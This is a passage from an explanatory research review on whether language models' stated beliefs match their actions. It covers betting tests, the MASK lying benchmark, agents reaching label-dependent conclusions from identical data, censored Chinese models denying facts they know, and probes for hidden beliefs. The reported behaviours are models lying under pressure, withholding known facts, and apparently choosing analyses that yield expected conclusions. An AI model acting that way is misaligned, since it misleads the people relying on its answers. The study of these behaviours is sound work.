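A model that gives a 30% chance that unemployment rose under Obama, and bets accordingly, will decline the bet at *r* = 2 and accept it at *r* = 4. If it says 30% but declines at both values and accepts only at *r* = 9, its revealed belief is between 10% and 20%.

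This calculation assumes that the model maximizes its expected points. A cautious model might decline a bet that is slightly in its favor, and the credence inferred from its bets would then be too low. Also offering bets that unemployment fell would help distinguish caution from low credence. A cautious model should require better odds on both sides, whereas a model with a lower credence should require them only when betting on a rise.

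### One belief behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses to each case, enough to separate a belief from the noise in any one answer.

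Three of the 16 responses were judgments of likelihood and 13 were decisions. One decision, such as whether to screen the patient, had no rule attached. The other 12 came with a rule, which the researchers expressed as a minimum probability, as a bet, or as how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For instance, "act if the probability is at least 20%" calls for the same choice as a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1.

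The researchers then looked for one number per case, *z*, that could explain all the responses. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit(probability of yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*),

where *z* is the inferred belief, and *a* and *b* stay the same for every case. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −*a*/*b*. The slope *b* must be positive, and it measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief. Suppose a model is evenly split about the 2-point bet when its belief is one third. With a slope of 3, it accepts the bet 1% of the time at a belief of 0.1 and 89% of the time at 0.5. With a slope of 0.5, those figures are 32% and 59%, so its belief says much less about what it will do.

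To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy by concordance, which is how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. Scores were much lower for weaker models.

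When language models judged kidney patients, adding a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions. An expressive language model would probably need a second number on contested facts, since predicting Dale's answer in the model of Bullock and colleagues takes both his credence and his taste for cheering. The kidney result may not carry over, because those models had no side to cheer for.

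For the best models, one directly stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Asking a capable model for a number is therefore a good way to measure its belief, at least on neutral questions. After the researchers accounted for the inferred belief, capable models' decisions added little information about the truth. This suggests that some of the sufficiency failures in the earlier medical study came from measuring belief with a single noisy answer.

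However, the belief isn't fully formed before the model starts reasoning. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 began five separate lines of reasoning about each case, and the researchers asked for a probability five times from each line. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Ruth, the imaginary Republican whose answer depended on which memories came to mind, would show a similar pattern. A probability and a decision from separate conversations can therefore disagree even if each follows sensibly from the reasoning before it.

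### Bets that contradicted the stated confidence

An earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), reached a much less favorable conclusion. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended.

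The researchers measured each model's confidence in two ways, by asking for a probability and by reading the probabilities it assigned to the words for true and false. Then they showed the model a market price, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet according to its own estimate. If a model estimates that an event has an 80% chance and the market price implies 45%, it should bet that the event will happen.

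The models bet on the side their stated confidence implied at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Each model's choice of side stayed about 90% consistent when the researchers changed how much the models should care about risk, so the bets weren't random.

In a warm-up, all the models except Gemma reliably picked the underpriced side of a market that gave a fair coin only a 25% chance of landing heads. A fair coin is an easy case, though, because neither outcome is more likely than the other. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market price is 75%, it should bet against the event even though the event will probably happen. A model that bets on the event because it expects the event to happen has made a betting mistake, and the bet doesn't show that its belief about the event is different.

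Seeing the price could also have changed the models' estimates, but this would explain only some of the reversals. A model that starts at 80% and sees a price of 45% might reasonably lower its estimate to 60%, and it should still bet on the same side. When the first estimate is just above the price, a small change can move it below. But even if every estimate were this close to the price, a model should still bet on the same side at least half the time.

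Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. The usual ways of asking a model about its confidence may miss whatever it relies on when it acts, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. The second is the "no stable belief" explanation from earlier in this report, and the consistency of the bets is some evidence against it.

### Why capable models look more coherent

The two studies differ partly because of the models they tested. Smolin and Wilder included recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and their weaker models also behaved incoherently. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the cut-offs in its instructions regardless of the wording.

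The same model also makes more coherent decisions when it reasons. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of past cases and asked them to label a new case as positive or negative. They repeated the question under nine sets of penalties, each requiring a different minimum probability for the positive label. As the minimum rises, a coherent decision maker should switch from positive to negative and never switch back. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always did so. With reasoning turned off, it did so for 82% to 90% of cases, depending on how complicated the data were, and Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so for 45% to 71%.

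Some of the mismatches were caused by errors of calculation rather than by belief. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.5 the probability outright, so that it only had to pick the action with the lower expected loss, it picked correctly 87% to 90% of the time when it answered without reasoning. Researchers who tested a contested fact this way and ignored such errors could easily mistake them for signs of insincerity.

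The tasks and the scoring differed as well. Smolin and Wilder's models only had to accept or decline a bet, while those of Pal and colleagues also had to compare their estimate with a market price. Under the equation for *z*, a model that gives a probability of 60% but declines a bet worth taking at anything above 33% still counts as coherent, as long as it becomes more willing to bet when its belief is stronger. Pal and colleagues would count the same model as contradicting itself.

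A model's coherence can even vary between tasks. In another of Pal and colleagues' experiments, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers checked whether it defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. A score of 1 meant perfect consistency. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which had bet badly, had the best scores at 0.84 and 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was often informative, yet they kept answering when heavy penalties for errors made it better to abstain.

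A model's words and actions may also differ because they were trained separately. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to make good decisions about hail warnings, without rewarding accurate probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, its losses from bad decisions fell by 0.184, but the losses that its stated probabilities would have caused fell by only 0.020. The model seems to have learned what to do without learning to state much better probabilities. A model that uses the right unemployment rate in a budget but gives the wrong one in conversation might likewise have learned two separate habits, rather than believing one figure and pretending to believe the other.

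### What neutral tasks leave untested

None of these studies specifically tested contested political facts. Metaculus has questions about politics, but Pal and colleagues did not compare them by which party an answer would please. The results make it reasonable to expect that a capable model can state a belief and act on it, but they don't show whether it still does so when a question names a president.

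A model imitating a partisan voice learned from text could pass all of these tests. If the question and the bet both mention Obama, his name may shift the model's stated probability and its choice by the same amount, so the two will agree. Catching this requires at least one task that leaves out the partisan cue. For example, the model could forecast tax revenue for an unnamed country whose figures match those of the United States from 2009 to 2016.

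Acting on a stated belief also doesn't make it accurate. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a kind of chess in which each side secretly chooses one of its own pieces as the target its opponent must capture to win. Before each move, the model estimated where its opponent's target was. In 62 cases, it captured a piece it had given at least a 50% chance of being the target, and it was right once. These cases were unusually hard, because a player is unlikely to leave its target where the opponent can take it.

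### The same data under different labels

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from agents that analyze data. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested whether changing only the label would change an agent's conclusion. The four agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They could write code, fit statistical models and decide which analysis to trust.

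Yang invented the data, so the right answers were known, and gave each dataset three labels:

| Question | Labels | Truth in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Does an exposure cause throat cancer? | COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X", alcohol | Yes, it raises the odds by 80% to 90% |
| Did manipulation move the winner's margin by more than 0.5 points? | United States, "country X", Venezuela (all 2024) | Yes, by about 0.9 points |
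| Would an invasion in 2028 probably succeed? | China against Taiwan, "State A" against "State B", Turkey against Cyprus | Yes, with a probability of 0.58 |

Each agent analyzed ten versions of each dataset five times under each label, for a total of 1,800 runs. Before these runs, Yang asked the agents to rate which claims were more likely, using 162 comparisons for each subject. All four agents rated alcohol as a more likely cause of throat cancer than vaccination, and a manipulated election as more likely in Venezuela than in the United States. They also rated Turkey as more likely to succeed than China.

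The conclusions mostly followed these prior beliefs. GLM-5.2 found a harmful effect in every run when the exposure was alcohol, but in 12% of runs when the same numbers described a vaccine. The gap was 88 percentage points for GLM, 84 for Claude and 70 for Gemini. The agents also reported more manipulation when the election data was labelled Venezuelan, and a higher chance of success for Turkey than for China.

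GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent whose yes-or-no conclusions did not depend on the label in the medical and military tasks, although the label had some effect in the election task. It had expressed the same prior beliefs about vaccines and alcohol as the other agents, so a strong prior belief doesn't have to determine the analysis. In its reasoning, it often applied one fixed rule, whether or not the result matched its expectations.

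### Prior belief or a biased search

Yang distinguishes three ways to interpret such results, each requiring more evidence than the last. A *framing effect* means only that the conclusion changes with the label. A *prior-aligned framing effect* means that it changes in the direction of what the agent already believed. *Motivated reasoning*, in Yang's sense, means that the agent also selectively searches for or weighs evidence to reach the conclusion its prior belief supports.

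It can be rational to interpret data in line with prior beliefs. Suppose an analyst starts with a 2% credence that a vaccine causes throat cancer and a 90% credence that alcohol does. In each case, the data are ten times as likely if the causal link is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the credences rise to 17% and 99%. The analyst should answer that the vaccine doesn't cause throat cancer and that alcohol does, even though the numbers in the two datasets are identical.

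Yang used a trap in the medical data to look for motivated reasoning. The records included how often people visited a doctor and how many medicines they took after the exposure. An analyst who wants the total effect should not adjust for these measurements, because part of the harm may show up in them. In the main version of the data, adjusting for them made a real harm look smaller. Yang then did another 600 runs with a second version, in which the exposure did no harm but the same adjustment made it look harmful.

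If an agent sincerely thought that the adjustment was right for vaccines but not for alcohol, it should have made the same choice in both versions. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the faulty adjustment:

| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No harm, alcohol | No harm, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
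| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude used the faulty adjustment for vaccines in 66% of runs when it hid a harm, and never when it would have made one appear. GLM and Gemini used it more often for vaccines when it hid a harm and more often for alcohol when it made one appear, so in both cases they used it more for the label where it gave the expected result.

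The agents also kept working longer when a correct analysis gave an unwelcome result. In the data with a real harm, Claude ran an average of 1.1 further commands after first fitting the right model if the exposure was alcohol, and 4.5 if it was a vaccine. For GLM, the averages were 1.9 and 4.2. In the data without a harm, every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol ran more further commands for alcohol than for the vaccine, but Claude's difference was only about a tenth of a command.

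Extra checking is weak evidence of bias, because a careful analyst should also recheck a surprising result. The choice of adjustment may be defensible too, since an analyst who isn't sure which method is right may reasonably distrust the one that indicates a vaccine causes throat cancer. Yang therefore calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right.

Gemini's results fit the milder interpretation better. It used the faulty adjustment in only 8% of the vaccine runs with a real harm, yet it must have answered no in at least 70% of them to produce its gap. So in most of these runs it avoided the faulty adjustment and still concluded that there was no effect. Its prior belief seems to have mattered more when it interpreted the result than when it chose the method.

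When Yang told GLM to find the total effect, the gap between the labels fell from 88 points to 72. It fell further, to 54, when the data description also stated that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. Some of the original slant therefore depended on how much the task left unspecified.

### Why this looks less like signaling

Expressive answers should weaken when someone needs the right number for a practical purpose. Dale can say that unemployment rose under Obama and still look up the true rate before he asks for a raise. The agents' slant on vaccines persisted when they fitted models to 20,000 patient records. It affected which analysis three of them trusted and the size of the effects they reported, and their conclusions matched beliefs they had stated separately beforehand. If they had only been repeating what one side says, one might have expected them to stop once they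 began the analysis. They behaved more like Frank, who means what he says, or Ruth, who stops searching too soon, than like Dale.

This is still an argument from likeness, and two other explanations need ruling out. Post-training may have discouraged the agents from saying that vaccines cause cancer or that an American election was rigged. The data without any real harm count against this as a full explanation:

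| Agent | Wrongly found harm from a vaccine | From "exposure X" | From alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 40% | 32% |

Suppression could explain why three agents found harm from a vaccine less often than from the unnamed exposure. It can't easily explain why they found harm from alcohol more often. (GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions depended less on the label here, but it was wrong about the vaccine more often than any other agent, so consistency did not make it accurate.)

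The agents may also have treated some mistakes as worse than others. Wrongly blaming a vaccine could do more harm than wrongly blaming alcohol, so an agent might require stronger evidence before blaming the vaccine. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish losses caused by mistaken beliefs from losses caused by such preferences. In Yang's experiment, a preference could explain different yes-or-no answers based on the same estimate, but the estimates changed too. In the original task, GLM's average odds ratio, which compares the odds of cancer with and without the exposure, was about 0.41 higher for alcohol than for the vaccine.

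The agents' prior beliefs were not obviously partisan, either. Alcohol does cause throat cancer, and someone with no interest in American politics could expect more fraud in a Venezuelan election than in an American one. Yang's labels involve subjects that divide American parties, but they don't isolate the effect of party. If agents analyzed identical unemployment figures under the names of a Democratic and a Republican president, different conclusions would be much harder to justify.

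## Statements that a model contradicts elsewhere

Yang's agents mostly reached conclusions that matched their previously stated beliefs. But a model can also give different answers in different conversations, as Dale does when he tells a pollster that unemployment rose under Obama but would bet that it fell. Such a contradiction suggests that one of the answers isn't sincere, but it doesn't show which one.

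### Asking neutrally and under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test for these contradictions from 1,500 examples, each based on a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). They asked the model about the claim neutrally in one conversation and gave it a reason to say something false in another. For example, a prompt might have the model draft a press release for a politician who boasts of getting poverty below 5%.

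The researchers treated a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief only if the model answered consistently. They asked the question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, added two related questions. If the replies conflicted, the researchers recorded that the model had no belief. Another language model identified the answer in each reply, and a program compared the answers. This procedure agreed with human labels in 86.4% of the cases the researchers checked. For about a quarter of the examples, the prompt supplied the facts, so the researchers assumed that the model knew them and skipped the neutral questions.

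Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants someone to accept as true. They didn't test for that intention, but chose situations in which a false reply could plausibly mislead someone and counted any mismatch between statement and belief as a lie. If a model gave the same false answer in both conversations, they counted the answer as inaccurate but honest, like that of the voter who sincerely believed unemployment had risen.

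The reported rates of lying range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Under pressure, no model plainly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. When models neither lied nor plainly stated their belief, they avoided the question or had no consistent belief.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure. Its replies matched their verdict 83.6% of the time. This suggests that many of the false statements were not simply mistakes, since the model could identify them when asked this way.

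Models that took more computing power to train were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring could explain part of the second result, because larger models answered the neutral questions more consistently, and an answer can be scored as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, reports that most of seven newer models fit the pattern, while two were much more honest than their training computing power would predict.

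### What recent scores measure

Several newer models have far better scores, though not all of them took the same test:

| Model | Version of the test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% dishonest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | MASK, 500 private examples | 95.3% honest |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MASK | 90.3% honest |
| Claude Mythos Preview | MASK | 95.4% honest |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% dishonest |
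| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% dishonest |

The first figure comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong that cites xAI's model card. The second comes from Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard on which the best score is about 96%. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic system card.

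The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so evasions and unclear beliefs both count in its favor. A model that answered the neutral questions at random would never be counted as lying, because its beliefs would be unclear. According to Scale Labs, evasions and unclear beliefs together make up roughly 25% to 35% of replies. If that range holds for a model with a score of 96%, the model stated its belief in only about 61% to 71% of cases.

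Grok's recent scores also depend on a change in the definition of a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* says that the "rectified" version doesn't count a reply as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The correction is reasonable, because an actor who delivers a false line isn't lying, but it means these scores don't show how much of the improvement over Grok Code Fast 1 is real. Some of it may be, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying.

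A low rate of lying is also weak evidence about political slant. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports "epistemic bias" of 20.4% and dishonesty of 0.67%. The bias test compares replies to opposite framings of the same contentious question to check for factual answers that favor one side and for opinions where the model should stay neutral. The published figure doesn't separate the two or show which side the answers favored.

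Ren and colleagues left out widely debated claims, so their results don't directly cover most contested facts. Extending their method to those facts would also misclassify some true statements as lies. Dale gives his expressive answer when a pollster asks him a neutral question with nothing at stake. He would say "rose" all three times, and the researchers would record that as his belief. If an editor then had him write a caption for a chart of official unemployment figures, he would write that the rate fell, and the researchers would count that as the lie.

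A language model that had learned a partisan voice from text could produce the same reversal. MASK works when pressure causes the distortion. If an ordinary question about Obama is enough to distort the answer, researchers need to measure belief with a task where only accuracy matters.

### Censored history as a test case

Developers have trained models to avoid or deny some political facts that the models appear to know. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models' answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They mainly tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

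The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 subjects and had the larger Qwen3 model answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. They scored the answers against more than 1,500 reference facts. These came from GPT-4.1 mini, an American model without the same censorship, and a Google model checked them.

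Qwen3 often refused to answer or gave false information, but it sometimes answered the same question correctly, which is evidence that it had learned the facts. These results can't show how common falsehoods are in Qwen3's answers generally, because the researchers selected questions that it answered badly. They also preferred questions with mixed answers to ones it always refused, so the selection partly explains the occasional correct answers.

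More convincing evidence comes from attempts to elicit the missing facts. The researchers tried changing the format of the conversation, including examples of accurate answers, and training the model further to be honest about unrelated subjects. For the smaller Qwen3 model, they pooled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as known if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The model's ordinary answers revealed 26% of the facts, and its answers after the honesty training revealed 73%. Since that training contained nothing about the censored subjects, the model must already have learned the additional facts.

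The honesty training may have worked partly by weakening the censorship, since training on ordinary conversations also made the answers more truthful. Either way, the training brought out information that the model had been withholding. None of the methods eliminated all false answers.

The models could also recognize their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a Qwen3 model one of its earlier answers as though another model had written it, the Qwen3 model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking the models directly to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The researchers had excluded answers that were partly true and partly false, so the task was easier than checking everything the models wrote.

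This success doesn't fully settle what Qwen3 believes. Just as Frank could guess what a Democrat would say, Qwen3 might be able to predict what Western sources say about Tiananmen and use their standard when someone asks it to check facts. It sometimes answers correctly without such a request, which makes this explanation less likely, but those answers could also come from imitating a different kind of writer.

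Using GPT-4.1 mini to supply the reference facts is reasonable for a question about what people use to commemorate Tiananmen. It would be a poor choice for a study of American partisan facts, because any slant in the model would carry over into the reference facts. Official statistics would avoid this problem for questions such as the change in unemployment.

### Facts that appear in the reasoning and not in the answer

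Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this comparison to audit the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed.

DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply on 12 topics. On another 72, or about 11%, the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords, although the reasoning contained at least one. Neither happened on any of 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. The omissions were most common for topics involving criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

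The researchers also had a related model, DeepSeek-V3, write answers from the same written reasoning. The original answers used words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" less often than DeepSeek-V3's answers did. On general topics, they more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a trace of propaganda, but such words are also common in business writing, so this part of the evidence is weak.

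The missing keywords are better evidence that something changes between reasoning and answer, but they can't show whether training or a separate filter caused the change. A model's written reasoning also may not describe how it reached its answer. Even when the reasoning and the answer agree, both may be missing information. About a quarter of the prompts on historical topics triggered censorship, yet the original answers on these topics stayed close to DeepSeek-V3's. The researchers suggest that the reasoning may already have left things out.

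The audit is also of limited use here because "Please comment on this issue" has no correct answer. A reply that changes the subject may be evasive without stating anything false.

### Training text or guardrails

A model may favor its home country because its training text does, which Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) call data bias, or because the developer added rules about what it may say, which they call guardrails. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, they asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and a model from the French company Mistral to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable).

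The ratings don't fit simple loyalty to a home country. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky favorably. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi. It also rated Taiwan and Japan the highest of the countries tested. Mistral's model didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did.

DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favorably in Chinese than in English. Chang and colleagues think the models' views come from the training text in each language. That seems plausible, especially since GPT-4o, an American model, showed broadly similar differences. But a developer can also apply stricter rules in Chinese, so a difference between languages isn't enough to identify the cause.

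The researchers' main evidence for guardrails is DeepSeek's written reasoning. When they asked it to rate Xi and justify the rating, it wrote that it had to credit him with China's development but avoid domestic policy. Its answer then declared resolute support for his leadership. The researchers take the reasoning as direct evidence of a rule. It does suggest one, but a model could also learn to discuss a head of state cautiously from ordinary Chinese writing. A comparison with the base model would be more informative.

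These ratings are opinions, so they can't show that any model got a fact wrong. The researchers tested factual claims in a second experiment, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o. They first told a model how favorably to regard a leader, then asked how much it agreed with false statements, such as that Donald Trump did not really lose the 2020 election. The more favorable the assigned attitude, the more the models agreed with false statements that flattered the leader. The assigned attitude had less effect on agreement with false statements that attacked a leader, especially in GPT-4o. DeepSeek rejected the attacks on Xi and Macron regardless of its assigned attitude.

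The researchers assigned the attitudes, as in a persona experiment, so the results don't show that DeepSeek's own more favorable rating of Xi makes it believe flattering falsehoods about him.

### How a probe works

All of these comparisons rely on text that a model writes. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also use a probe. While a model reads a statement, it computes long lists of numbers, known as hidden states. The researchers collect the hidden states for many statements whose truth they know, then look for a weighted sum of the numbers that separates true statements from false ones. A simple probe has the form

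*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the list of numbers for one statement, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.4, and training the probe produced weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum would be 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.82. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

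Training the probe doesn't change the model, so researchers can fit the probe on undisputed statements, such as ones about cities, and then apply it to a claim about unemployment. The probe could classify "unemployment rose under Obama" as false even though the model writes that it's true.

### Three ways a probe and an answer can disagree

Early studies found that probes were often slightly more accurate than models' answers, and some researchers compared this to deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, pointed out that a probe and an answer can disagree for other reasons. They distinguished three cases, which I illustrate here with invented numbers:

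| Type of disagreement | The model's answer | The probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 95% sure that unemployment rose | 55% sure that it fell |
| "Deception" | 95% sure that unemployment rose | 95% sure that it fell |
| Heterogeneity | More reliable on questions about jobs | More reliable on questions about inflation |

In a confabulation, the model answers confidently although the probe finds little evidence either way. The model resembles a respondent who guesses, except that its answer sounds certain. Heterogeneity appears only across many questions, when the probe and the model's answers are accurate on different questions. The researchers put "deception" in quotation marks because they were not claiming that the models intended to mislead anyone.

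They tested two models that were already old in 2023, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True-or-false statements | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On the science questions, combining the probe with the model's answers gave better results than either alone, so each must have contained information the other lacked. Most disagreements between them were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only on the true-or-false statements, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's answers to those statements were about as accurate as guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the result substantially. A badly worded question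 is therefore a simpler explanation for these disagreements than concealment.

The probe also had an advantage in the comparison because it had learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true-or-false statements, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the general questions.

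### Newer internal evidence

Casademunt and colleagues tested probes on the censored Qwen3 models. They used pairs of training examples that contained the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one example the user had asked for accurate information, and in the other for false information. The resulting probe classified false answers about censored history nearly as well as the smaller model did when judging its own answers. The probe did worse for the larger model.

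The researchers take this as evidence that the models internally represent the truth of their censored statements. The probe's training data support a slightly different interpretation. Because the statements in each pair were identical, the probe could only learn what changes when a user asks for falsehoods, not what separates true statements from false ones. Its success suggests that Qwen3's internal activity during censored answers resembles its activity when instructed to mislead, which would be hard to explain if Qwen3 sincerely believed those answers. The evidence is also not fully independent, because the researchers used answers to some censored questions to choose among versions of the probe.

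Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with the probabilities it gives to possible answers, without training a probe. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, did this with 12 claims about health. Models chose one of seven answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and stated their confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers calculated

gap = stated confidence − (1 − *H*),

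where *H* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the seven answers. It is 0 if one answer gets all the probability and 1 if all seven get equal shares. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, *H* is 0.36. If it also says it is 90% confident, the gap is 0.90 − 0.64 = 0.26, so its words express more certainty than its probabilities do.

The models then read a counterclaim. Its source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. In Qwen3.5 9B, the correlation between the gap and the size of position changes was only 0.18. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap had no clear relationship to persuasion, but changes in the spread of probabilities correlated with changes of position at 0.19. Each measure explains less than 4% of the variation. The gap measures overconfidence rather than concealment, since a model can overstate its confidence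 in an answer it would still rely on.

### A probe for truth or for what people say

An accurate probe may still not track what the model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein warned that it may instead track something that coincides with truth on undisputed claims, such as what people usually write or what one party's supporters say.

Suppose one probe tracks truth and another tracks what Democrats tend to say. Based on the polls described earlier in this report, they should behave as follows:

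| Statement | Truth | Probe for truth | Probe for what Democrats say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | True |
| Unemployment fell under Obama | True | True | True |
| Inflation fell under Reagan | True | True | False |

Both probes appear to work on the first two statements. The third separates them, because more than half of strong Democrats in 1988 said that inflation had got worse. A fair test therefore needs true and false statements that favor each party. It also needs common misconceptions and little-known truths, to check that the probe isn't just measuring how often people repeat a claim.

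The same objection applies to the censored models. English-language accounts of Tiananmen contradict the Chinese government's version, so a probe that tracked what most of Qwen3's training text says might mark the official version as false. The paired examples make this less likely, because the statements in each pair are identical and therefore equally common in that text. But the probe might instead be detecting a cautious or official style that the model also uses when it misleads.

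Liu and colleagues note that a probe can find a feature in a model's activity that doesn't affect the model's output, and can miss a feature that the model has. So if a probe and an answer disagree about unemployment, it would help to know which one matches the unemployment figure the model uses in a budget.

### Suppression and signaling

A model that hides what it knows about Tiananmen and one that repeats a partisan line about unemployment may both contradict their statements elsewhere, but the causes are different. The first is like a press officer whose employer forbids her to discuss layoffs. Her omissions reflect her employer's rules, not her own loyalties. The second is like Dale, who has no such employer. He enjoys criticizing Obama, so he says that unemployment rose.

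In trained suppression, a developer decides that the model should not give certain answers, sometimes because the law requires it. Qiu and colleagues note that Chinese rules require AI systems to conform with state ideology. A model can pick up expressive answers from text without any such decision by a developer.

Undoing post-training should therefore bring back the facts that a censored model withholds. It could strengthen an expressive habit, however, because the base model imitates partisans even more readily.

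A developer may suppress an answer by using a voice that the model has already learned. Qwen3's false answers about Uyghur culture read much like official Chinese statements. The developer may only have made that official voice more likely on the subject, without teaching the model those sentences. The words would then come from signaling in the text the model originally learned from, and the developer's training would explain why the model uses them. Comparing the base model with the assistant could show how much the original text and the developer's training each contributed.

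The Chinese results are good evidence that a model can know a fact and deny it, but poor evidence of how often American models do this with unemployment figures. Qwen3's developer had a strong reason to keep the model from saying what it had learned about Tiananmen. Nobody has shown that an American developer has done the same with the unemployment rate. If an American model gives a partisan answer about unemployment, a mistaken belief or a voice learned from its training text is a more likely explanation than deliberate suppression.

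## An evaluation that could separate the explanations

Each test described so far leaves at least two explanations possible. Running several tests on the same questions would rule out more explanations. Researchers have tried most parts of the design proposed below separately, largely on neutral subjects, but nobody appears to have combined them on contested facts.

### Which questions to ask

The evaluation could have 400 contested questions, each with one answer that suits Democrats and one that suits Republicans. Each question would specify an official statistic and the dates it covers. Researchers should survey party supporters to find out which answer suits which party, because researchers' guesses are often wrong, as Roush and Sood found.

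Half of the questions are about the past. The correct answer favors Democrats on 100 of them and Republicans on the other 100, so a model can't do well by always taking one side. These questions can detect a model that denies something it learned.

The remaining 200 questions resolve only after the model's training data ends, so any lean must come from how the model forms an estimate. Nobody can balance these questions in advance. A single recession could also settle dozens of them in one party's favor and make a good forecaster look biased, so the questions should cover many unrelated subjects.

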